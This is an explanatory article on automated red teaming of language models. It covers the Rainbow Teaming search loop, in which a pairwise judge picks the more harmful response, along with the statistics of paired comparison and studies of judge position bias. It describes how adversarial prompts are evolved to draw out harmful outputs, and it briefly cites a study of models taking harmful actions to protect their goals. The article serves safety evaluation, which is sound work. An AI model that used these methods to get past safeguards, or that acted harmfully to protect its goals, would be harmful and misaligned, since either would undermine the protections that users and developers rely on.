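# Pairwise AI judgments of harm as the selection signal in automated red teaming

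## How a "which is more harmful" verdict steers a search

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. To red-team a large language model, testers write prompts that might draw out something the model ought to refuse, such as help with a fraud, abuse of an ethnic group or encouragement to self-harm. Skilled people testing by hand probe more deeply than a fixed list of questions does. But manual testing is expensive, hard to reproduce and difficult to extend to every new model and category of harm, according to *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025).

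Automated red teaming uses software to write test prompts. In early work, notably by Perez and colleagues in 2022, one language model wrote prompts to test another. According to *TriPlay-RL* (2026), this work showed that the idea was feasible, but the prompts lacked variety and the method needed many queries for each success. Many later systems treat the task as a search. A search loop alters a prompt, sends the new version to the model under test (the target), compares the result with the previous one, keeps the better prompt and repeats the process from that prompt.

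In one influential design, the search decides which of two prompts is better by having a second language model, the judge, read the target's response to each and pick the more harmful one. The search keeps the prompt that produced that response and derives later prompts from it. The judge's verdict is therefore the search's fitness signal, a term from evolutionary computing for whatever decides which candidates are kept. When a judge grades a finished set of responses, its errors affect only the grades. During a search, an error also makes the search keep the wrong prompt, which changes the prompts that come next. How far the results can be trusted therefore depends on how well the verdicts measure harm.

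### Keeping many winners at once

A search that keeps only the most harmful prompt tends to find one trick and repeat it. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a search that maximises a single harmfulness number can keep selecting the same effective family of attacks. A developer who fixes that one weakness learns little about the others. To avoid this repetition, quality-diversity search builds a collection of solutions, each good of its kind and different from the rest.

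The best-known algorithm of this type is MAP-Elites. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains it with the example of robot design. Suppose an engineer wants fast robots and wants to know how speed depends on height and weight. The engineer draws a grid with height along one side and weight along the other, where each cell holds the fastest robot found so far with that combination. The program fills some cells with random designs. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, copies the design there with random changes, and measures the new robot's speed, height and weight. The height and weight determine which cell the new robot belongs in. If that cell is empty, the program adds the new robot. If the cell holds a slower robot, the program replaces it with the new one.

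The grid is the archive. The robot that holds a cell is the incumbent (Mouret and Clune call it an elite), and the new robot that might replace it is the candidate.

Searching all the cells together helps partly because a design from one cell may need only a small change to do well in a distant one. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for individual cells than separate searches of those cells did. Mouret's web page *Quality Diversity Algorithms* lists later uses of the method outside robotics, including Google's AlphaEvolve, a system for mathematical discovery, and the search for adversarial prompts against Meta's Llama 3.

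The original MAP-Elites algorithm compares two numbers to decide whether a new solution replaces the one in a cell. A robot that moves at 3 metres per second replaces one that moves at 2, and only a robot faster than 3 can then replace it. The recorded speed in a cell therefore never falls during a run. Harm can't be measured directly as speed can, so applying MAP-Elites to harmful responses requires either inventing a numerical score for harm or doing without one.

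### One iteration of Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) did not use a numeric score to decide whether a new prompt should replace an old one. Its archive for safety testing is a grid of ten risk categories (including criminal planning, self-harm, and fraud and scams) and ten attack styles (including role play, slang and misspellings). Each of the 100 cells can hold one prompt. Besides the target model, the loop uses a mutator, which is a language model that rewrites prompts, and a judge. The mutator and judge were both instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023.

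Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a doctoral thesis, sets the procedure out in pseudocode. An iteration begins with two choices. The loop draws a parent prompt uniformly at random from the archive, say the incumbent for criminal planning by role play. It also draws a destination cell, say fraud and scams with misspellings. This second draw is far from uniform. Every cell carries a score F between 0 and 1, which is the probability that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, assigns to the stored response being unsafe. The chance of choosing cell z is proportional to

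exp(−F(z) / t), with t = 0.1,

so a cell whose score is 0.5 is about 150 times as likely to come up as a cell whose score is 1. The loop thus spends most of its effort where its prompts are weakest. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign, but the comment beside it and the surrounding text both specify a bias towards low scores.)

The mutator then rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the destination cell's risk category and once to fit its attack style. Unlike the program in the robot example, which measured each new design to decide where to file it, the loop picks the destination cell before it creates the prompt. It therefore doesn't need an error-prone classifier, but no step checks that the finished prompt belongs in the cell.

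The program then filters out near-copies. It computes BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, between the candidate and its parent, and drops the candidate if the score reaches 0.6. This removes about 24% of the rewritten prompts. With the filter, GPT-4 labelled the responses to 92% of the archived prompts unsafe, compared with 99% without it, but the unfiltered archives consisted largely of the same few prompts in different cells.

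A candidate that passes goes to the target, which produces one response. If the destination cell is empty, the candidate fills it without a verdict. Otherwise, the judge compares the new response with the incumbent's stored response. If the new one wins, the candidate's prompt, response and Llama Guard score replace the incumbent's. If it loses, the loop discards the candidate.

The loop never sends the incumbent's prompt to the target again, although a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different tries. Samvelyan and colleagues allow for this variation in a separate benchmark test, where they generate four responses to every prompt. In the loop, the judge compares a single response from each of two prompts, and the result is treated as a comparison of the prompts themselves. A prompt that happened to draw one unusually harmful response therefore keeps that advantage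 for as long as it holds the cell.

Samvelyan and colleagues call the Llama Guard score "fitness", but it only directs the loop towards particular cells. Whether a prompt survives in an occupied cell depends on the judge's verdict alone. Samvelyan recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that the first version instead kept whichever prompt got the higher classifier probability. The search then found odd texts that led the classifier to label safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled up with prompts that did not work. The team switched to a pairwise judge to fix this, and the judge did better in a later side-by-side test of the two designs.

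### How many verdicts a run takes

A full run lasts 2,000 iterations. Each iteration makes two calls to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge, so the judge receives 8,000 of the run's 14,000 calls. Samvelyan and colleagues say that a model able to judge accurately in a single call would considerably reduce the compute needed. A run typically took about two days on a cluster of A100 GPUs.

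Each of those calls handles a batch of 16 to 64 prompts. Even with batches of 16, a run generates 32,000 candidates. If the filter removes its usual quarter, the average cell gets about 240 challengers over the run, and cells with low scores get more. The prompt that ends up in a cell results from a long series of comparisons, each between a new candidate and the prompt in the cell at the time.

The archive keeps only the latest winner in each cell. It holds no ranking of earlier prompts, and the procedure never compares a new incumbent with older ones it has already discarded. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) makes a related criticism of single-prompt cells, which is that overwriting an incumbent discards a prompt that might have been a useful parent later.

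Parents matter because the search depends on reusing the prompts it finds. Samvelyan and colleagues tested one variant that wrote every prompt from scratch and another that altered prompts only within their own cells, and the full method outperformed both. But reusing prompts across cells also spreads mistakes. The loop draws parents uniformly, so each prompt in a full archive is the parent of about one candidate in a hundred, whether or not it deserved its place.

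### What the judge reads and what it may answer

The judge's instructions describe it as an assistant to developers who want to find and fix weaknesses in language models. It must decide which of two responses is more unethical, illegal or dangerous, or violates the usual safety standards more severely. A response counts as worse if it uses offensive or violent language, glorifies dangerous behaviour or gives step-by-step guidance for a crime. It counts as better if it refuses, explains why the request was harmful or suggests an ethical alternative.

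The list gives no weights, so the judge has to make trade-offs anew for each pair. It must decide, for example, whether a page of slurs is worse than a vague plan for a burglary, or whether detailed instructions that end in a warning are worse than sketchy ones that do not.

Samvelyan and colleagues show the judge only the two responses, not the prompts that produced them. This keeps the wording of an alarming prompt from influencing the verdict on a harmless answer, but it also removes context. The two responses answer different prompts, and a passage that reads like instructions for a crime may be a scene the prompt asked for in a story, or may have nothing to do with the request.

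The judge answers with only the label of one response, without reasons or a degree of confidence, and in the safety setting it cannot declare a tie. Leaving out ties looks deliberate, because the same paper includes a version of the loop for trivia questions in which the judge may answer "unclear", with worked examples of when it should. Many pairs in safety testing would seem to call for that answer. Well-trained targets refuse most crude requests, so the judge probably often sees two polite refusals and still has to name one as more harmful.

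To guard against a judge that favours whichever response comes first (or last), the loop asks the judge about each pair four times, twice in each order, and takes a majority vote. The vote can tie 2–2, and would do so on every pair if the judge always chose the first response. The paper gives no rule for ties, but the description in the paper is that the candidate replaces the incumbent if the candidate wins, which suggests that the incumbent stays after a tie.

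### Results, and who checked them

The attack success rate is the share of archived prompts for which an evaluator labels the target's response harmful. After 2,000 iterations, it was about 92% for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures are averages over three runs with GPT-4 as the evaluator, and GPT-4 played no part in steering the search. Llama Guard, the second evaluator, gave similar figures but is less independent, because the search used its scores to choose which cells to work on.

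The archives can also supply training data. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts from twelve archives, and the success rate of attacks from three further archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. A new run of the loop against the retrained model still reached a 39% success rate. According to the thesis, Meta also used the method to evaluate and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models. A judge's preferences can therefore pass from the archive into the training data of a model that many people use.

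As evidence that the evaluators can be trusted, Samvelyan and colleagues compared them with four of the paper's authors, who labelled 100 responses as safe or unsafe. The annotators agreed with one another 83% of the time, while GPT-4 agreed with them 81% of the time and Llama Guard 78%. Since the annotators labelled about 70% of the responses unsafe, two people labelling at random at that rate would agree on about 58%.

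All of these figures come from the models that grade the finished archive, which give each response a yes-or-no label. The judge inside the loop compares two responses, and Samvelyan and colleagues report no human check of its verdicts. They cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that language models agree with people more when comparing two answers than when grading one. That study was about the general quality of chatbot answers, not how harmful they were.

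The success rates are some indirect evidence that the judge can tell a refusal from a harmful answer, since an archive could hardly reach 92% otherwise. But once most cells hold prompts that work, the judge is mostly comparing two harmful responses, and the success rate doesn't measure whether it ranks those correctly. Replacements continued after the archive had filled with successful prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues interpret this as continued refinement, but a judge that chose at random between harmful responses would also have produced continued replacements.

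Other results in the paper show how much measured success can depend on the evaluator. In a test on 100 harmful behaviours from the JailbreakBench benchmark, Llama Guard counted 66 successful prompts covering 41 behaviours. The benchmark's own classifier counted 8 successful prompts covering 7 behaviours in the same attack set. In a cybersecurity version of the loop, the automatic evaluator labelled every archived prompt a success against all four targets, while human experts put the rate between 80% and 94%. *What Counts as Attack Success* (2026) isolates this effect by applying eight commonly used evaluators to the same model outputs on 520 behaviours.

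### Later loops, and what they ask of a judge

The models in the Rainbow Teaming experiments are now several generations old, but newer systems have kept the search loop and changed the judging. *T-MAP* (2026) applies the loop to agents, which are language models that act through tools such as e-mail and file systems. Its archive has 64 cells. A judge sorts each attempt into one of four levels, from outright refusal to full completion of the harmful task, and a new prompt replaces the one in its cell if it reaches a higher level. If both reach the same level, the judge compares them directly. On average, 57.8% of the final prompts led the agent to complete the harmful task, against 32.5% for an evolutionary baseline modelled on Rainbow Teaming, though most of the improvement probably comes from how T-MAP learns from failed tool calls.

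Dang and colleagues dropped pairwise comparison altogether. Their loop keeps every prompt whose response a small classifier assigns a probability above 0.6 of being unsafe, so a cell can hold many prompts and the program can score them all in parallel. Against one target, Ministral 8B, it produced about 10,400 distinct prompts with a success rate of 95.6%, compared with 100 prompts and 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming. Llama Guard 3 8B measured those success rates, and the 1B version of the same model steered the search, so some of the gap may reflect biases that the two versions share. Which fitness signal is better is still in dispute.

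In *ASTRA* (2025), a project that red-teams AI coding assistants, success on one task dropped between two rounds of testing. Manual inspection traced the drop mainly to noise in the verdicts of the judge used during the search.

A search loop that uses pairwise verdicts to decide which candidates survive needs a judge whose verdicts are repeatable. If the same two responses can produce a different winner when the judge is called again or sees them in another order, candidates can replace incumbents by chance. The verdicts must also be free of cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because a cycle can keep changing a cell's contents indefinitely without making them more harmful.

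Both of those properties are internal to the judge, and a judge could have them while consistently preferring the wrong responses. Its verdicts must also agree with real harm, or the loop will select prompts whose responses merely resemble what the judge has learned to call harmful. Finally, the judge's confidence must track its accuracy. Unless verdicts given at 95% confidence are right more often than those given at 55%, confidence can't be used to decide which replacements to check again.

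## Turning pairwise verdicts into a scale of harm

A judge's verdict ranks two responses by harm but does not show how far apart they are. Since the 1920s, psychologists and statisticians have developed methods for turning many such verdicts into a score for each item. These methods also show what conditions the verdicts must meet to measure harm on a single scale, and how an evaluator can tell when they don't meet them.

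### Two models of a comparison

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested why people contradict themselves when they compare things. Someone who compares the same two samples of handwriting on different days may prefer a different one each time. Thurstone supposed that an item makes a slightly different impression at each viewing, that these impressions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around a typical value, and that the person reports which of the two momentary impressions is stronger. The closer together the two typical values are, the more often the verdict flips, so researchers can work out the distance between them from the share of comparisons each item wins.

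In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, the impressions of every item vary by the same amount, and the impression of one item does not affect that of the other. The distance between two scores is then

S₁ − S₂ = √2 · z(p),

where p is the share of comparisons that item 1 wins, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. The unit is the spread of the impressions themselves. An item that wins 76% of its comparisons with another is one unit ahead of it.

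Equal spread is a strong assumption. In an example from Thurstone's companion article, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, sample C beats B in 71% of comparisons and B beats A in 71%, although one gap is one and a half times as wide as the other. The win rates match because impressions vary more where the gap is wider. Impressions of a response that sets real instructions inside a story might also vary more, since a judge could read it as fiction one time and as a manual the next.

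Evaluations of language models more often use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response i a latent harm score s_i, a number that nobody observes directly, and sets

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one unit gives 73%, two units 88% and three units 95%.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to work on chess that Zermelo published in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley recalls coming to the subject through sensory testing, in which people judge qualities such as taste and smell that usually have no measurement scale. The Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic curve where Thurstone's uses a bell curve, and the two give very similar results in practice.

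The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from an assumption about choice. Under Luce's choice axiom, the chance of choosing A from a short list equals A's chance in the full list, divided by the combined full-list chances of everything on the short list. The odds between A and B then stay the same whatever else is on the list, and a list of two gives the Bradley-Terry model. Odds therefore multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats D at 3 to 1, A must beat D at 6 to 1.

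A judge of harm may not meet the model's conditions. Giving each response one number assumes that harm is a single quantity, but the Rainbow Teaming judge's instructions mix offensive language, glorification and practical help with crime. The model also treats every verdict as an independent draw, but repeated calls to one language model may repeat the same misreading of a passage. Finally, a response must keep the same score whatever it is compared with. Thurstone knew of exceptions, such as an unusually fine handwriting sample that can make its neighbour look worse than it would alone.

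### Fitting the scores

To fit the model, a program looks for the scores that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. If the verdicts are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of its verdicts. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, give the condition that the best scores satisfy:

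w_i = Σ_j m_ij · P(i beats j),

where w_i is the number of wins for response i, and m_ij is the number of times the judge compared i with j. Each response's actual wins must equal the wins that the scores predict for it.

Suppose a judge compares four responses, A, B, C and D. It compares five of the six pairs 60 times each, with varied wording and in both orders, but never compares A with D.

| Response | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Wins over D | Total wins | Fitted score |
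|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 42 | 43 | not compared | 85 | 0.90 |
| B | 18 | – | 39 | 44 | 101 | 0.20 |
| C | 17 | 21 | – | 41 | 79 | −0.20 |
| D | not compared | 16 | 19 | – | 35 | −0.90 |

The scores give A a 67% chance of beating B and a 75% chance of beating C. Over 60 comparisons with each, that predicts 40 + 45 = 85 wins, which is A's total in the table. B has more wins than A but a lower score, because B took part in 180 comparisons and A in only 120.

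The scores also predict the result for the missing pair. A's score is 1.79 higher than D's (before rounding), so A should beat D with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.79)), or 86%. Bradley works through a real example, a taste test in which people made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product but never compared the third with the fourth. The fitted values imply that 62% of people would prefer the third.

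Such predictions depend on a chain of comparisons linking every response to every other. Hamilton and colleagues explain that finite scores also require each group to have at least one win over the other, however the responses are divided into two groups. If a flat refusal loses every comparison, this condition fails and maximum likelihood gives the refusal a score of minus infinity. Programs avoid this with a small correction. According to Hamilton and Tawn, one widely used default treats ten wins out of ten as 9.7.

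### Why the scale has no zero

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to all four scores in the example would leave every predicted probability unchanged, so the verdicts cannot determine the overall level. Programs set it by convention, often by making the scores add up to zero, as in the table.

A score of 0.90 therefore means only that A ranks as more harmful than the average of these four responses. Four refusals that differ in how curt they are could produce the same table of wins as four workable plans for arson. To call a response harmful, an evaluator needs information from outside the comparisons, such as a yes-or-no label or a reference response that people have already classified.

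The judge also determines the scale's unit. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called the unit of such scales "frankly subjective", but pointed out that the method still allows checks of internal consistency. A judge whose verdicts vary less will place the same four responses further apart, so a one-unit gap for one judge may not equal a one-unit gap for another.

A language model set to give its most probable answer may return the same verdict on every call, in which case repeating the question adds no information about how far apart two items are in harm. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) instead used the probability that the judge assigned to each possible answer, counting it as a fraction of a win. This gave more accurate estimates than counting whole wins, but the estimated distances then depend on how well calibrated those probabilities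 are.

### How a misfit shows

The fit uses only each response's total wins and the number of times the judge compared each pair, so the scores can look reasonable even when the model is wrong. If A instead beat B 55 times, B beat C 52 times, and A and C each beat the other 30 times, with D's results unchanged, every total and every fitted score would stay the same. But those scores predict 45 wins for A over C, and A would have only 30.

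Bradley describes a standard test for this. For each cell of the table, it squares the difference between the actual and predicted wins, divides by the predicted wins, and adds up the results. The total is 1.4 for the original table and about 55 for the altered one. If the model were right, the total for a table like this would exceed 6.0 only about one time in 20. The test is possible because the judge compared five pairs, two more than the three needed to place four responses on a scale.

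In Bradley's experience, the model usually fits data from food and consumer tests. When it doesn't, one or more items often have a characteristic that the others lack, which may affect the comparisons involving them. A response full of slurs could have this effect when compared with three sets of practical instructions, because the judge might weigh insult against usefulness differently in each comparison.

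A single surprising verdict can also be informative, depending on the pair. In the original example, a verdict for D over A is one-sixth as probable as the reverse, while a verdict for C over B is two-thirds as probable as the reverse. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) uses this property to separate two kinds of inconsistency. The model predicts frequent flips between responses with similar scores, but flips between responses with very different scores suggest that the judge has made a mistake or that a single scale doesn't describe its verdicts.

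### Adding ties and order

The basic model forces a winner in every comparison. Davidson extended it in 1970 to allow ties. Writing π_i for exp(s_i), the probability of a tie is

P(tie) = ν√(π_i π_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j)),

where ν sets how readily the judge declares one. The chance that i wins has the same denominator, with π_i on top. Ties are most likely between equal responses, and the odds between the two possible winners stay as they were. With ν = 1, two equal responses tie a third of the time, while A and D from the example tie 26% of the time, and A still wins six of every seven comparisons that produce a winner.

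Some judges, such as the one in Rainbow Teaming's safety tests, are not allowed to declare a tie. If two responses are equally harmful, such a judge should pick each about half the time over many independent verdicts, and the fit will then give them nearly equal scores. An evaluator can't tell from a single verdict whether the responses really differ or the judge was just forced to choose. Allowing ties would not give the scale a zero point for harm either, because two equally dangerous answers can tie just as two refusals can.

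Another extension deals with position bias, the tendency to favour whichever response comes first or last. One version, which Bradley credits to Beaver, amounts to adding a constant b to the lead of the response that comes first:

P(i beats j when i comes first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j + b))).

A positive b means the judge favours the first position, and a negative b means it favours the second. The program estimates b along with the scores if the record shows which response came first. One can also use the model to test whether b differs from zero and whether it is the same for every pair.

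Many evaluators ask in both orders and average the results, but Bradley points out that, under these models, this does not remove the order effect exactly. Suppose b is 1 and A should beat B 67% of the time. A then wins 84% of comparisons when it comes first and 42% when it comes second, for an average of 63%. Averaging keeps A ahead but makes the gap look smaller than it is. If a search made only one call, with A in second place, B would win more often than A.

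### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, best known from chess, can use the same curve in different units:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. One Bradley-Terry unit equals about 174 points, so A's lead over D in the example is about 311 points.

In chess, the Elo system usually adjusts two players' ratings after each game, by more when the result is a surprise. The final ratings therefore depend partly on the order of the games, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once. Xu and colleagues had a judge compare the answers of every pair among 20 language models, whereas leaderboards of this type had usually compared each model with one fixed opponent. They then fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results and converted them to Elo points. Elo ratings have no natural zero, so a high rating for harm would mean only that a response beat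 most of the others in its pool.

### What a replace-if-better loop throws away

Rainbow Teaming's search loop keeps only the latest winner, so it never fits a scale. A unanimous vote and a three-to-one vote for the candidate have the same effect, although they provide different evidence about how much the two responses differ in harm.

Logging every verdict would recover only some of this information. A rejected candidate has lost its only contest, and the current incumbent has lost none, so maximum likelihood would give infinite scores if the votes in those contests were unanimous. The log also could not be used to test whether the verdicts fit one scale, even after thousands of iterations. Each candidate adds one new response and only one new pair, so a cell's history never includes the extra pairs that revealed the misfit in the example.

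The current incumbent is, by itself, weak evidence of which response is most harmful. This kind of loop resembles the "winner stays on" rule of pub pool tables, which Hamilton and colleagues include among the routes to the Bradley-Terry model. If the four responses in the example competed for one cell, with a random challenger each time and one verdict deciding each contest, each response would hold the cell in the long run for a share of the time proportional to exp(s_i). A would hold it half the time, B a quarter, C a sixth and D a twelfth, so at a random moment there would be a 50% chance that the incumbent was not the most harmful response. These shares don't carry over directly to a real loop, because it writes new prompts instead of recalling old ones, and a majority vote is less erratic than one verdict.

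### When past results choose the next pair

Schools and examination boards have used paired comparison to grade work that is hard to mark against a list of criteria. Comparing every pair would take too long, so some systems choose each new pair based on earlier results. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a British trial in which 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons among 357 design portfolios, less than 6% of the possible pairs. In the first four rounds, the software paired portfolios with equal numbers of wins, as a Swiss-system chess tournament does. After that, it looked for pairs in which one portfolio was a 2-to-1 favourite, because a verdict that the scores already predict with near certainty adds little information.

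The reported reliability of such systems was very high, meaning that most of the variation in scores seemed to reflect real differences in quality. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, tested this with simulations and found that adaptive pairing could substantially inflate the reliability statistic. Even with random data, it could exceed 0.8 out of a maximum of 1.

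Coin-flip verdicts show how this could happen. After four rounds, about one item in sixteen has won every comparison by luck. The system then pairs these items mostly with other lucky ones, and each goes on to win about half its comparisons. Because their opponents are also rated highly, winning half keeps their scores high, and they face few unlucky items that could bring those scores down. The fitted scores spread out, and the reliability statistic counts much of that spread as real differences between items.

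Hamilton and Tawn measured the related distortion in the scores themselves. They simulated assessments of 100 items with 20 comparisons each, 1,000 times for every combination of settings. With random pairing, all four corrections they tested greatly reduced the bias. With Swiss pairing, only one was effective, and it was not the one in common use. The effective correction adds a small number of imaginary wins in each direction to every pair, including pairs the judges never compared. A further correction based on bootstrapping, which uses simulated repetitions to estimate the error, removed most of the bias.

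The criticism led the company behind the trial's software to modify its algorithm, Kimbell reports, and another large provider to stop exploring adaptive pairing, according to Hamilton and Tawn. Inflated reliability also has other causes. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, in *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*, note earlier findings that the same statistic can overestimate reliability when judges hold different standards or when the items differ little.

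A search loop also chooses its comparisons adaptively, since only a response that has won is compared with a new one. A long run of wins by one response is therefore weak evidence that the judge is reliable. Evaluators can measure reliability better by collecting separate verdicts on randomly chosen pairs, or on every pair in a small sample.

### A fitted scale of harmful actions

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) did the second of these in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They needed a measure of how severe the model they were studying judges each harm to be. That model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model well behind the current frontier.

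Jaipersaud and Creager wrote 22 one-line descriptions of harmful actions. Eighteen covered six categories, including deception, coercion and sabotage, with a low, middle and high level of intended severity in each. The other four were reference outcomes, ranging from making someone wait ten more minutes for an online service to causing a hundred deaths. The model compared all 231 pairs under five wordings of the question and in both orders. For each pair, they averaged the probabilities the model gave to each answer, then fitted a Bradley-Terry scale to the averages.

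The scale predicted which action the model would call worse in 98% of pairs, and the exceptions were mostly pairs with nearly equal scores. A scale fitted without some of the comparisons still predicted the direction of 96% of those left out. Dropping any one wording or reversing the order of the options barely changed the ranking, with a Spearman correlation (1 for identical rankings) of at least 0.96. Because the model compared every pair, adaptive selection of pairs can't account for these results.

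This is good evidence that a language model's verdicts about harm can fit a single scale. It concerns one model's consistency with itself, though the order also broadly matched the severity that Jaipersaud and Creager intended. They point out that the scale has no absolute zero. The reference outcomes let a reader see which actions the model ranks above or below a month's lost income, but the point at which an action becomes unacceptable has to be set some other way.

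Described actions should be much easier to order than a target's responses. One description, of cancelling an emergency dispatch and "knowingly leaving one person to die", states both the act and its consequence, so the model doesn't have to work out what would follow. A free-form response may run to several paragraphs, combine a warning with instructions, or present a crime as fiction. The judge must decide whether the instructions would work and how much the warning matters, and in Rainbow Teaming it must do so without seeing the prompt. Responses can also vary more in length and tone than one-line descriptions do.

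Another result from the same study suggests that added context can change a ranking. Jaipersaud and Creager measured how strongly the model leaned towards doing harm in 94 conflicts between a goal and a harmful action. They presented each conflict first in a few plain lines and then as a short fictional scenario. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.69. The rankings reflect the model's inclination to act rather than its view of severity, so they are only indirect evidence about a judge.

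The descriptions ranged from a ten-minute delay to mass death, and most pairs were far enough apart for the model to order them consistently. Its few departures from its own scale occurred on close pairs. As a search loop's archive fills with successful prompts, a larger share of the pairs the judge compares tends to be close.

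## Position bias and repeatability

When two responses are similarly harmful, a judge's verdict can change for reasons unrelated to harm. The judge may answer differently when it receives exactly the same text again (run-to-run variation), or its verdict may depend on the order of the two responses (position bias). A majority vote over repeated calls averages out run-to-run variation, but it doesn't reduce position bias if the order stays the same, because every call favors the same position.

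To test for position bias, evaluators have the judge compare each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Swap consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response both times. Many studies report the complement, called inconsistency or swap error. If the judge may declare ties, a tie counts as consistent only if the judge declares it in both orders.

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, trace the study of position bias to two early papers. Zheng and colleagues documented the bias in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of chatbot test conversations. Wang and colleagues then showed that changing the order of answers could change how models ranked. The usual remedy, judging each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, also comes from Zheng and colleagues.

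### Asking the same question again

Whether a judge gives the same verdict on a repeated prompt depends partly on its temperature setting. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and temperature controls how randomly it picks among them. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable word, so the same prompt should produce the same verdict.

Shaik and colleagues tested four small open-weight judges. On 100 pairs, they asked each question again in the same order and then in the reverse order. They also measured how often swapping the order changed the verdict on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark with a reference verdict for each pair, and 1,802 pairs from MT-Bench.

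| Judge | Changed on repeating (of 100) | Changed on swapping (of 100) | Changed on swapping, JudgeBench | Changed on swapping, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 47 | 50% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 19 | 31% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 30 | 37% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 43 | 40% | 19% |

A team that only repeated its questions would have found all four judges perfectly reliable.

At higher temperatures, verdicts vary between runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for their pair, but the rate varied widely between pairs. About three pairs in ten got the same verdict in every run, while 28% got a minority verdict in more than a fifth of runs. Matching the 50-run majority 95% of the time took 11 runs on average. Yagubyan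 shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so position bias probably accounts for some of this variation.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked about 800 pairs 20 times each and concluded that a single verdict matches the most common one for its pair at least 97% of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found much more variation. They measured agreement across three runs on MT-Bench with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Llama 3.1 scored 0.27 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.51, both well below the usual threshold of 0.8, although newer and larger models did better on another task.

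Judges that check a response against a written criterion also differ in repeatability. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language model called Luna gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 items. Jev, a specialised decision model, changed its verdict on about 3% of items over five passes through a set of chemistry answers, all of them items where its average probability was close to 50%.

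These studies used different tasks, settings and measures, so their results do not combine into a typical rate. However, a team running a search loop can easily measure run-to-run variation with its own judge and settings.

### Reversing the order

Feng and colleagues built SAGE, a test suite that measures a judge's consistency without human labels. In a preliminary check on 1,120 pairs of answers, reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The judges could declare ties, so some of these inconsistencies were wins that became ties.

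Run-to-run variation could explain only a little of this if the three judges were as steady as the repeat test suggests. If each verdict differs from the judge's usual answer at most 3% of the time, one or both verdicts will differ on at most about 6% of pairs. Temperature also made almost no difference on SAGE's harder pairs, where Qwen3-4B was inconsistent about 38% of the time at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9.

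The full test has 650 questions with six answers each, and each judge compares every pair of answers to a question in both orders. The six answers come from models of very different ability in the easy version and from a single model in the hard version. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 judges, was inconsistent on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones, while GPT-5-Chat was inconsistent on 14% and 44%. The gap fits a wider pattern of judges being inconsistent mostly on close pairs.

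People were also inconsistent, on 15% of easy pairs and 33% of hard ones. Feng and colleagues showed the two orders to different people, so the human figures include disagreements between individuals, and the comparison favors the models.

A swap test shows how often the verdict changes, but estimating how strongly the judge favours a slot takes a further step. In the previous section's model with order effect b, if A leads B by d, A's log-odds of winning (the natural logarithm of its odds) are d + b when A comes first and d − b when it comes second. An evaluator who only runs the order with A first can estimate d + b, but can't tell whether the judge prefers A or favours the first slot. Running both orders separates the two effects, because the average of the two log-odds is d and half their difference is b.

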